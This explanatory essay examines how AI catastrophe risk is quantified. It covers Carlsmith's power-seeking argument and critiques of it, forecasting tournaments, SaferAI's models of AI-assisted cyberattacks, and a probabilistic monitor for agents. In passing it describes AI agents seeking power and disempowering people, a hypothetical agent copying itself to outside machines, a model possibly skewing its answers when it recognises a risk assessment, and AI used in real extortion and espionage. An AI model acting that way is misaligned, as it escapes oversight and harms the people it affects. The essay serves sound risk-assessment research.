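Thorstad's overall estimate was more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. Thorstad's probability was 400 times lower for the third, about the difficulty of building safe agents, and 80 times lower for the fifth, about disempowerment. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI agents would seek power at all and doubted that people would lose control permanently. The first premise, about when the technology arrives, explains little of the spread in estimates, and Thorstad considered it more likely than Carlsmith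 did.

The superforecasters considered the first half of the argument more likely than Carlsmith did. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, compared with his 21 percent. But their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent. They expected people to build these agents and to find them hard to make safe, but they thought people would contain the damage.

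In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith says that these results changed his views only somewhat, because the written arguments had not persuaded him and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions that take decades to resolve. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the sixth premise, which he sees as largely a matter of ethics.

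Other people who worked through the argument reached estimates close to Carlsmith's. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, entered his own numbers before looking at the report's and got 3 percent, then decided 4 percent would be better. Shah's agreement with Carlsmith is weak evidence for the estimate, since both worked in the same small field and used the same six premises.

### The multiple stage fallacy

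Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65 percent, although his six answers multiply to 44 percent. He chose the higher figure partly because he suspected that long chains of premises bias forecasters towards low numbers.

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of surviving each one, which multiplies to about 0.016. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this forecast as a clear example of an error he had been warning people about. By late March 2016, according to the Alignment Forum's article *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed the first four stages and prediction markets gave him a 75 percent chance of the nomination, whereas Silver's figures for the remaining two stages implied 25 percent (0.5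 × 0.5).

Trump's victory alone does not show that 2 percent was wrong, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is more informative because it suggests that Silver had not allowed for how much passing the early stages would reveal about the later ones.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a candidate has durable support, in which case he passes each stage with probability 0.95. Otherwise he passes each with probability 0.45. The chance of passing any one stage, considered alone, is then

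0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5

just as in Silver's estimate. But the chance of passing all six is

0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ = 0.081

or 8 percent, five times the 1.6 percent that comes from multiplying the halves. Every stage he passes makes it more likely that his support is durable, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from stage to stage: 50, 55, 62, 71, 79 and 86 percent. After four stages, his chance of winning is 68 percent.

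The chain rule is sound, and a forecaster who enters those rising probabilities gets the right answer. The difficulty is psychological, because estimating the fifth of Carlsmith's premises means imagining a world in which AI agents have already done $1 trillion of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, and then judging how competent its governments probably are. Someone who pictures today's governments instead will give too low a probability.

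A second source of bias is reluctance to give probabilities close to 1. A reader of Carlsmith's collection of reviews pointed out that anyone can add conditions that are almost certain to hold, such as the universe not suddenly collapsing. If a forecaster is too modest to give any of them more than 99 percent, ten such conditions lower the product by about a tenth. If the limit is 90 percent, they lower it by about two-thirds.

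Carlsmith knew of both problems and tried to check for them by compressing the argument into three premises. He put the probability that the agents are feasible at 65 percent, that safe ones are much harder to build at 35 percent, and that a catastrophe follows if so at 20 percent. The product is again about 5 percent. This is weak reassurance because, as he admits, he already knew the answer from the longer version and was trying to be consistent with it.

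The reviewers provide slightly better evidence. Garfinkel was surprised that his own answers multiplied to only 0.4 percent and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1 percent was five times the product of their medians, though this comparison is imperfect because the median of several people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Still, both gaps, like Kokotajlo's, are in the direction we would expect if the objection is right.

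In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method. Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them) would work. Kaufman denies adding stages to get a low answer. He says he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had been high enough. He argues that going through the steps makes people think about what has to happen and protects them from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long or difficult a project will be. The two bad examples show that a forecaster should compare the product with a direct estimate and investigate if they differ widely, but they can't establish that the method usually fails.

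### Other routes to the same outcome

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain also underestimates the total probability of a harm that can happen without one of the links. Carlsmith says the product is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous agent by accident, even though deploying it didn't look attractive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

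The third premise is the most important one to check, because Carlsmith considers it more likely false than true. The chance that the first two premises hold and the third fails is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 31 percent, and the product includes no risk from those cases. If all three premises hold, Carlsmith's numbers give a 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 25 percent, chance of catastrophe. If the chance were a quarter as large when only the third fails, or about 6 percent, those cases would add 0.31 × 0.06, about 2 percentage points, and raise the total from 5 to 7 percent.

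Routes that don't involve an AI taking power can add to the total probability of catastrophe. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, by 2070. Its scenario model gives a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control. Including other catastrophes that AGI could cause or worsen raises the figure to 12 percent. People who quote a "probability of doom" often don't specify whether they mean loss of control alone or all of these catastrophes.

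Some reviewers wanted to reverse the argument. Nate Soares, whose estimate was the one above 77 percent, thought survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. Lifland, whose overall estimate was 30 percent, similarly objected in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the report addresses how people might avoid a catastrophe instead of how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

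The framing can change the answer greatly. If a good outcome requires five successes, each with an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, its probability is only 33 percent. But a forecaster who lists the requirements for survival can repeat Silver's mistakes in the pessimistic direction. Neither this list nor a list of the steps to catastrophe is neutral, and if the two give very different answers, at least one contains a bad conditional probability or an unnecessary step.

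There is also a dispute about how to handle uncertainty in the probabilities themselves. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* calculates a distribution of risks from a range of values for each step. Its best estimate is 1.6 percent, and it concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. It argues that averages are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. But a decision-maker usually needs the average. If there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent, the typical value is 1 percent, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 5.9 percent.

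### When detail raises an estimate

People can also overestimate the probability of a chain of events if they hear it as a story. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional analysts at a forecasting conference about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both the suspension and an invasion. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

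Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the sequence easier to imagine. A detailed story about an AI takeover could have the same effect, and Carlsmith worries that the scenario is "a very specific way things could go". Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is a good defence against this, because adding a step can never raise the product.

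The defence doesn't work for a list of alternative routes, where the probabilities are added. In an experiment that Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58 percent on average. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73 percent. Splitting a category into parts reminds people of cases they would otherwise overlook, as the full fault tree did for people asked why a car wouldn't start. It can also lead people to give each part too much weight.

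So a forecaster may estimate too low a probability for a catastrophe by splitting it into necessary steps, or too high a probability by splitting it into alternative routes. These biases could cancel out in an analysis that does both, but there is no good reason to expect them to be the same size.

Experiments on whether breaking a problem into parts improves accuracy have had mixed results. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying estimates of their components. Breaking the problem down helped when the quantity was very large and unfamiliar, but often made estimates of more ordinary quantities worse. In a 1993 experiment by Max Henrion and colleagues, it improved neither the accuracy nor the calibration of people's probability distributions.

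These participants estimated quantities with known answers, so the results apply only loosely to Carlsmith's premises. MacGregor and Armstrong's finding is mildly encouraging, since the chance of an AI catastrophe is unfamiliar. But a person who is too optimistic about one of Carlsmith's last three premises will probably be too optimistic about the others, so the errors are unlikely to cancel.

### Whether the numbers should inform policy

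In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on such forecasts, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a forecaster whose number supports such a restriction must be able to justify that number to a sceptic.

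They consider three ways to do so. The first is to count similar cases, as in car insurance, but they argue that no past event is similar enough to human extinction through AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because physics connects the size of an impact with its frequency, and they have seen thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is to point to the forecaster's record on other questions.

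A forecaster's track record is of little use here because it can hardly reveal errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would need to make around 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better under a common scoring rule. The number is so large partly because one of them may happen to get easier events. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts each would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone has made.

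In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the forecasts as useful for policy. She argues that explicit probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. She adds that these probabilities can complement scenarios and verbal predictions.

The other reply is that the estimates are unreliable, but that this doesn't favour inaction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, pointed out that someone who distrusts all the forecasts can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk. Englander suggested policies that make sense across a range of possible risk levels.

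Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against any policy that depends on whether the risk is 1 percent or 5 percent, but a weaker one against using the six premises to organise a debate. Thorstad and Carlsmith can see from the table that they should argue about disempowerment and the difficulty of building safe agents, even if none of the numbers is accurate.

### Tournaments and conditional trees

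In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts, other specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds. One participant later commented under Carlsmith's post on the superforecasters that there had been hardly any arguing, at least in their subgroup.

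The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a longer discussion with fewer people. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work by 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The two groups' forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 began about 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved much. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing.

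Participants also looked for short-term cruxes, events in the next few years that would change the forecasts of one group or both. The institute has developed a method for finding such events, which it calls conditional trees. An expert names an event that would soon be observable and estimates its probability, then the probability of catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. Each branch can then split again on a further event. Where E is the event and C the catastrophe, the numbers must satisfy

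P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

Suppose E is an incident in which an AI agent copies itself to outside computers and people need weeks to remove it. An expert gives E a 20 percent chance by 2030 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 26 percent if E happens and 6 percent if it doesn't. The overall estimate must then be 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.06, or 10 percent. These probabilities are observational, so E may raise the estimate by revealing how capable and uncontrolled the agents are, even if it does nothing to cause the later catastrophe.

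The events in Carlsmith's chain are steps towards the catastrophe, whereas those in a conditional tree only have to be informative. This gives forecasters something to check long before 2070. As Carlsmith explains, a consistent forecaster can never give more than a 50 percent probability to an estimate doubling, or more than 10 percent to it rising tenfold. Someone whose estimate is 1 percent, but who fully expects it to be 5 percent after the next impressive AI system, should raise it now.

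In the adversarial collaboration, however, resolving one of the best short-term cruxes would, on average, close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement was about questions that will not be settled in the next few years.

Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts can now be checked, and they underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given 8.6 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. Across this and the three other AI benchmarks in the institute's review of the forecasts, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, compared with 24.6 percent for the AI experts.

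This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve. It is much weaker evidence about the last three of Carlsmith's premises, where he and the superforecasters disagree. If their probability for the first premise rose from 80 to 100 percent, the product of their medians would increase only from 0.21 to 0.26 percent. The superforecasters may also be wrong about whether people could contain a failure, but a mathematics competition doesn't test that.

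### Estimates in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of a conference on existential risk surveyed their invitees, most of whom lead organisations or research on the subject. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and all the answers fell between 5 and 95 percent.

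The median is five times Carlsmith's original figure, but the two are hard to compare. The survey covered 30 more years and every cause, not just AI. It also counted disempowerment whether or not it was a catastrophe, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. Some excluded futures in which people deliberately hand over power to AI systems that share many of their values. The organisers chose people who work on these risks, so the result is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

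Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines accounted for about 6 percent of the variation. Like the reviewers in 2021, respondents disagreed mostly about what happens after people build the technology.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he describes himself as substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there.

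## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Carlsmith and the reviewers had no past AI takeovers to count. Cyberattacks happen every day, and criminals already use AI in them, so the harm should be easier to estimate. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published nine models of such attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) explains how the models were built.

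AI companies mostly decide on safeguards by testing what a system can do. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only the source of a risk, and that the harm also depends on who uses the system, whom they attack and what defences they meet. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, compares the work to the Reactor Safety Study, whose numbers were disputed but definite enough for critics to correct.

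### Four factors and a chain of steps

Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and method. They range from phishing by amateurs, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money, to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

For each scenario they estimate

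expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The nine models split the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 broad categories, such as getting into a network, spreading through it and stealing data. A tree for one network as detailed as those in the reactor study would need data that hardly anyone has, and no single network is typical.

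An attack succeeds only if every step in the model succeeds, so the chain rule gives

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ means that step i succeeds and B is the AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Each step is conditional only on the one before it. That is enough if nobody can complete a step without having completed all the earlier ones. Real attackers repeat steps and change their order, so the formula is an approximation.

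Here is an invented scenario in which criminals attack small firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| Chance of spreading, once in | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of locking the files, once spread | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
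| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected yearly damage | $60 million | $216 million | 3.6 |

No single number rises by more than a third, but the total more than triples.

If an attacker has two ways to get in and can try both, the models use the OR rule from fault trees. If the two ways succeed independently with chances of 0.2 and 0.125, the chance of getting in is 0.2 + 0.125 − 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.3. If the attacker has time for only one and picks each half the time, the chance is the average, about 0.16.

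Murray and colleagues also calculate how much each factor contributes to the increase. Since the ratios multiply, their logarithms add. In the example, the chance of success doubles, so it accounts for ln 2 / ln 3.6, or 54 percent, of the increase. No factor contributed the most in all nine real models. This breakdown could help defenders decide where to spend money, even if the total increase is wrong.

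### A benchmark score as a shared parent

The models are Bayesian networks, graphs in which each variable has a probability distribution given its direct parents. The benchmark score is a parent of the steps and of quantities such as the number of attackers. Some factors depend on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and others on *BountyBench* (2025), a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

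A shared parent accounts for some of the dependence between steps. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each of two steps succeeds 80 percent of the time with a strong system and 20 percent with a weak one. Each step then succeeds half the time overall, and multiplying those two overall probabilities gives 25 percent. The true chance that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2², or 34 percent. The network gives the correct figure because it multiplies the steps' probabilities separately for strong and weak systems, then averages the results.

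It does not account for causes that the score leaves out, such as the victim's security. An attacker who has got into a firm has probably found one with poor security, so the next step is easier than average. Experts have to remember to allow for this, as did the forecasters who multiplied Carlsmith's premises.

The arrows from the score are also not strictly causal. Training an AI system on the answers to Cybench would raise the score without increasing the damage. The score is useful only as a sign of abilities that have no separate node in the network.

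### Nine experts in two rounds

Murray and colleagues used police reports, security companies' figures and news coverage to estimate the damage cyberattacks cause without AI. No such data connect a benchmark score to the success of an attack, so they estimated that link through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from people with relevant knowledge. An expert also reviewed each model.

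Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They were asked how likely a given kind of attacker would be to complete a given step against a given target if the attacker had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The answer is an interventional probability, since the expert imagines giving the attacker the system.

For every question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop, then answered alone again. One scenario, ransomware against small firms, had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 sets of answers in each round. This scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

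The experts' answers were uneven. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group has some reason to be less certain and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The group agreed much more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1.

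### From ranges to a distribution

To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to each one. For quantities they used a curve with a minimum a, a peak m and a maximum b, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert's curve for the number of groups runs from 60 to 300 and peaks at 120, its mean is 140. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore give too low a total whenever the ranges extend further above the best guesses than below them.

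A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Drawing all the values from the same expert each time affects the result. If one expert thinks AI changes nothing and another thinks it triples both the number of attacks and the chance of success, keeping each expert's answers together gives an average increase of (1 + 9) / 2, or fivefold, while mixing their answers gives the product of the two factors' averages, 2 × 2, or fourfold.

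The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. It therefore doesn't give the chance of a catastrophic year, which Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve would. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they should model rare, very costly attacks separately.

### Simulated experts

The nine experts worked on only one scenario because of the cost. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also tests language models as substitutes for expert panels, gives the reasoning behind this approach: a model trained on a vast technical literature may have learned enough to make useful estimates, and it is cheap enough to ask about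 everything.

On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so halving the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack reduces the total to an eighth. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

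In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. The biggest increase was for phishing by amateurs. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Murray and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attackers.

The two exceptions, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, are not good evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, and this alone can lower the mean. Suppose the estimate without AI has a best guess of 100 and a range from 50 to 600, which gives a mean of 175. A simulated expert who expects a small increase gives a best guess of 110 and a range from 90 to 130, which gives a mean of 110. The mean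 falls by 37 percent even though the best guess rises by 10 percent.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They consider the models useful for comparisons, such as ranking which defences to improve first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similar view of the reactor study in 1979. But the error from narrow ranges doesn't cancel out in a comparison, because it is largest where the original estimate was most lopsided.

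### A network for deciding when to act

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network for deciding whether an AI system has crossed a threshold beyond which the risk is intolerable. Many AI companies have published such thresholds, but Jackson and colleagues found that most were yes-or-no tests of capability with undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". The AI company Magic set a more specific threshold, which included a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks.

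Their network ends in a node for the threshold itself. Its parents can include defences as well as the AI system's abilities. Take an invented version for phishing with two parents, where the table gives the probability that the threshold has been crossed:

| | Weak email filters | Good email filters |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes convincing messages | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| AI does not | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the AI writes convincing messages and, independently, a 50 percent chance that the filters are weak. The probability that the threshold has been crossed is then 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.19. If a test shows that the messages are convincing, this probability rises to 0.4, and if everyone then installs good filters, it falls to 0.2. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If we learn only that the threshold has been crossed, the probability that the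 filters are weak is 0.15 / 0.19, or 79 percent. SaferAI's networks can't be used to answer such questions in general, because Murray and colleagues collected only the probabilities needed to calculate the chance of a successful attack.

This flexibility can require many probabilities, because a node with ten yes-or-no parents needs one for each of the 1,024 combinations of their values. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers adapting to filters while the filters adapt to attackers.

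A more serious problem is that it can be unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. The sample threshold that Jackson and colleagues use for illustration includes a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threats, and they admit that it keeps some of the vagueness they criticise. Two people could watch the same year of attacks and disagree about whether such a shift had happened, so there would be no way to check whether a probability of 0.4 for it was well calibrated. Jackson and colleagues also accept that how much risk is intolerable is a question for society, not statistics.

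### Objections from a workshop

Members of both teams later held a workshop with 22 experts. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), they compare the two designs and describe the problems neither has solved.

One problem is that SaferAI treats the factors as independent once the benchmark score is known, but attackers try more often when attacks pay well. In the ransomware example, suppose that groups make either 80 attempts a year at $350,000 of damage each or 40 attempts at $150,000, with equal probability. The averages are still 60 and $250,000, but the expected yearly damage is $245 million, not $216 million. Modelling such correlations is possible, but the number of pairs grows from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. SaferAI replies that experts would also have to guess the strength of each correlation, and that bad guesses could do more harm than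 leaving the correlations out.

The models also hold defences fixed, so they estimate how much damage there would be if attackers had this AI system and nothing else changed. A forecast for a real year would have to account for defenders having AI too. If better defences halved the chance of success in the example, the damage with AI would be $108 million, which is half the model's estimate but still 1.8 times the figure without AI. Murray and colleagues left defenders out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That may be true for small firms and poorly funded utilities, but it is an assumption, and a policymaker might want to change how fast defenders adopt AI.

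The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and several workshop participants regarded totals from such models as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is large, but not that a system is safe. However, the total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high, and assuming that defences stay fixed may well make them too high.

Using AI to estimate the risk from AI is also circular. This is especially so in SaferAI's case, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the simulated experts and its Cybench result helped define the "state of the art" whose effects they estimated. A more capable system might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and skew its answers. Because few human experts know both AI and cybersecurity, the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues does not reject simulated experts, but recommends combining them with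 human judgement and testing them where the true answers are known. Checking agreement with human experts is a weaker test, since both may rely on the same published reports.

The workshop participants mostly favoured building several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Two models could give different estimates of the total damage and still show that the same defence would reduce it most. That match is reassuring only if the models don't share a mistake, since a shared mistake could produce the same wrong result in both.

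### Asking for the total directly

A commenter on SaferAI's summary, addressed there as Fabien, doubted that the steps help. He suggested describing an AI system to experts in detail and asking them how much damage it would cause. The experts could then account for effects that the formula omits, such as a surge of attacks after a profitable one, or governments intervening once losses became extreme.

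*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used this approach in another field, asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI systems reached certain abilities.

SaferAI answered that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from. It also cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s that favour breaking questions down, though other experiments have had mixed results. Fabien replied that experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps combine, and that SaferAI hides this disagreement by choosing the formula itself. SaferAI responded that people who give different totals may be imagining different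 attacks.

Fabien's objection is strong where the structure of the problem is uncertain, as it is for how defenders and governments will react. It doesn't show that direct estimates are more accurate, and nobody has compared the two methods on these scenarios. SaferAI would like to use both and look for the source of any difference in their results, but has so far lacked the time and money.

### The benchmarks in 2026

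Murray and colleagues ran their models for two levels of AI. The first was the state of the art in autumn 2025, when the best systems solved about 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The second, "saturated", was a hypothetical future system that could solve every task in both. Estimated damage was clearly higher at the saturated level.

This happened with Cybench within months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts. The older Claude Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score.

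The leading systems of 2026 appear to have no published BountyBench scores. The data page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* covers ten agents and has results for only 28 percent of agent-task combinations. This gap matters because the human experts' risk estimates depended much more on BountyBench than on Cybench. A rough substitute is Vals AI's *CyberBench*, a different test of finding and repairing security flaws, on which the best system scored 80 percent in November 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become too capable for the test suite of the UK's AI Security Institute.

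The "saturated" setting is therefore a better description of current AI than the one labelled "state of the art", although the BountyBench half of it is unconfirmed. It is also the highest setting, so once a system solves every task, the models estimate the same damage for any more capable successor. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the same problem in comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, where scores on many benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they hid a real difference in skill.

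Real damage has not necessarily risen to the "saturated" estimate, because Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI system. Anthropic released the stronger version of Mythos Preview only to participants in its Project Glasswing, and other systems have safeguards that attackers must get around. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets access, a factor they left out because safeguards in 2025 were easy to evade.

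### Checking the models against real attacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that numerical predictions are easier to refute than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures barely change, the model is wrong somewhere. But SaferAI has not compared its models with incident data, and the data available in 2026 would not allow a good test.

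Victims often don't disclose attacks, and attackers publish little about their failures, so the success rate of each step is mostly unknown. Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether an attacker used AI. Estimates of the damage from the same kind of attack differ widely between sources, and the totals also change for reasons other than AI. Murray and colleagues cite figures from the company Chainalysis in which ransomware payments reached a record in 2023 and then fell by 36 percent. A tenfold increase would be noticeable despite changes of that size, but an increase of a third might not be.

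Jackson and colleagues cite an industry group that counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. This increase alone doesn't show how many of the attacks were due to AI. Estimating that requires knowing how many there would have been without it. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, it gets harder to find attacks without AI to compare with.

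A single incident can still confirm that a causal path exists. In 2025, according to Anthropic, a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network by giving it evidence from before such events and checking whether it would have predicted them. But two cases are little evidence of whether a yearly rate is right.

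Testing one link at a time is more promising. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices an AI system and others none, then compare how many in each group complete a task. If they assign people at random, the difference directly estimates an interventional probability that the experts could only guess. Such a study can't include elite state hackers or future AI systems. For the probabilities it can't estimate, modellers can vary each input to see which ones the result depends on, and keep a list of assumptions to revisit whenever a much stronger AI system appears.

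### What the law asks for

Regulators have begun to ask for risk models, but there is no agreed way to validate them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks, which include cyberattacks, biological and other mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Measure 3.3, which covers the modelling, applies to providers of the most advanced models. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them.

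California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their assessments and safeguards. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither the Code nor SB 53 prescribes a way to calculate how likely that result is.

Some workshop participants thought developers should have to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators should be free to challenge them. The workshop paper also warns that an organisation that sells its services to a developer should not later audit that developer's model.

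## Household and driving agents watched by learned models

The experts who estimated the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks had few records of how each step of a real attack turned out, but an AI agent's steps are much easier to record. Researchers can run an agent many times in a simulator, count how often one situation leads to another, and treat the frequencies as probabilities. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that works this way, and its 2026 revision tests the monitor on a simulated household agent and a simulated self-driving car. The monitor intervenes when the probability that the agent will stay safe falls below a set threshold.

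### From recorded runs to a chain

In the main example, a user asks a household agent to prepare dinner. The agent starts heating water on the stove, then leaves to fetch a package from the porch. The safety rule is that the agent must not be out of the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. Neither turning on the stove nor fetching the package breaks this rule, but the danger grows while the agent is away.

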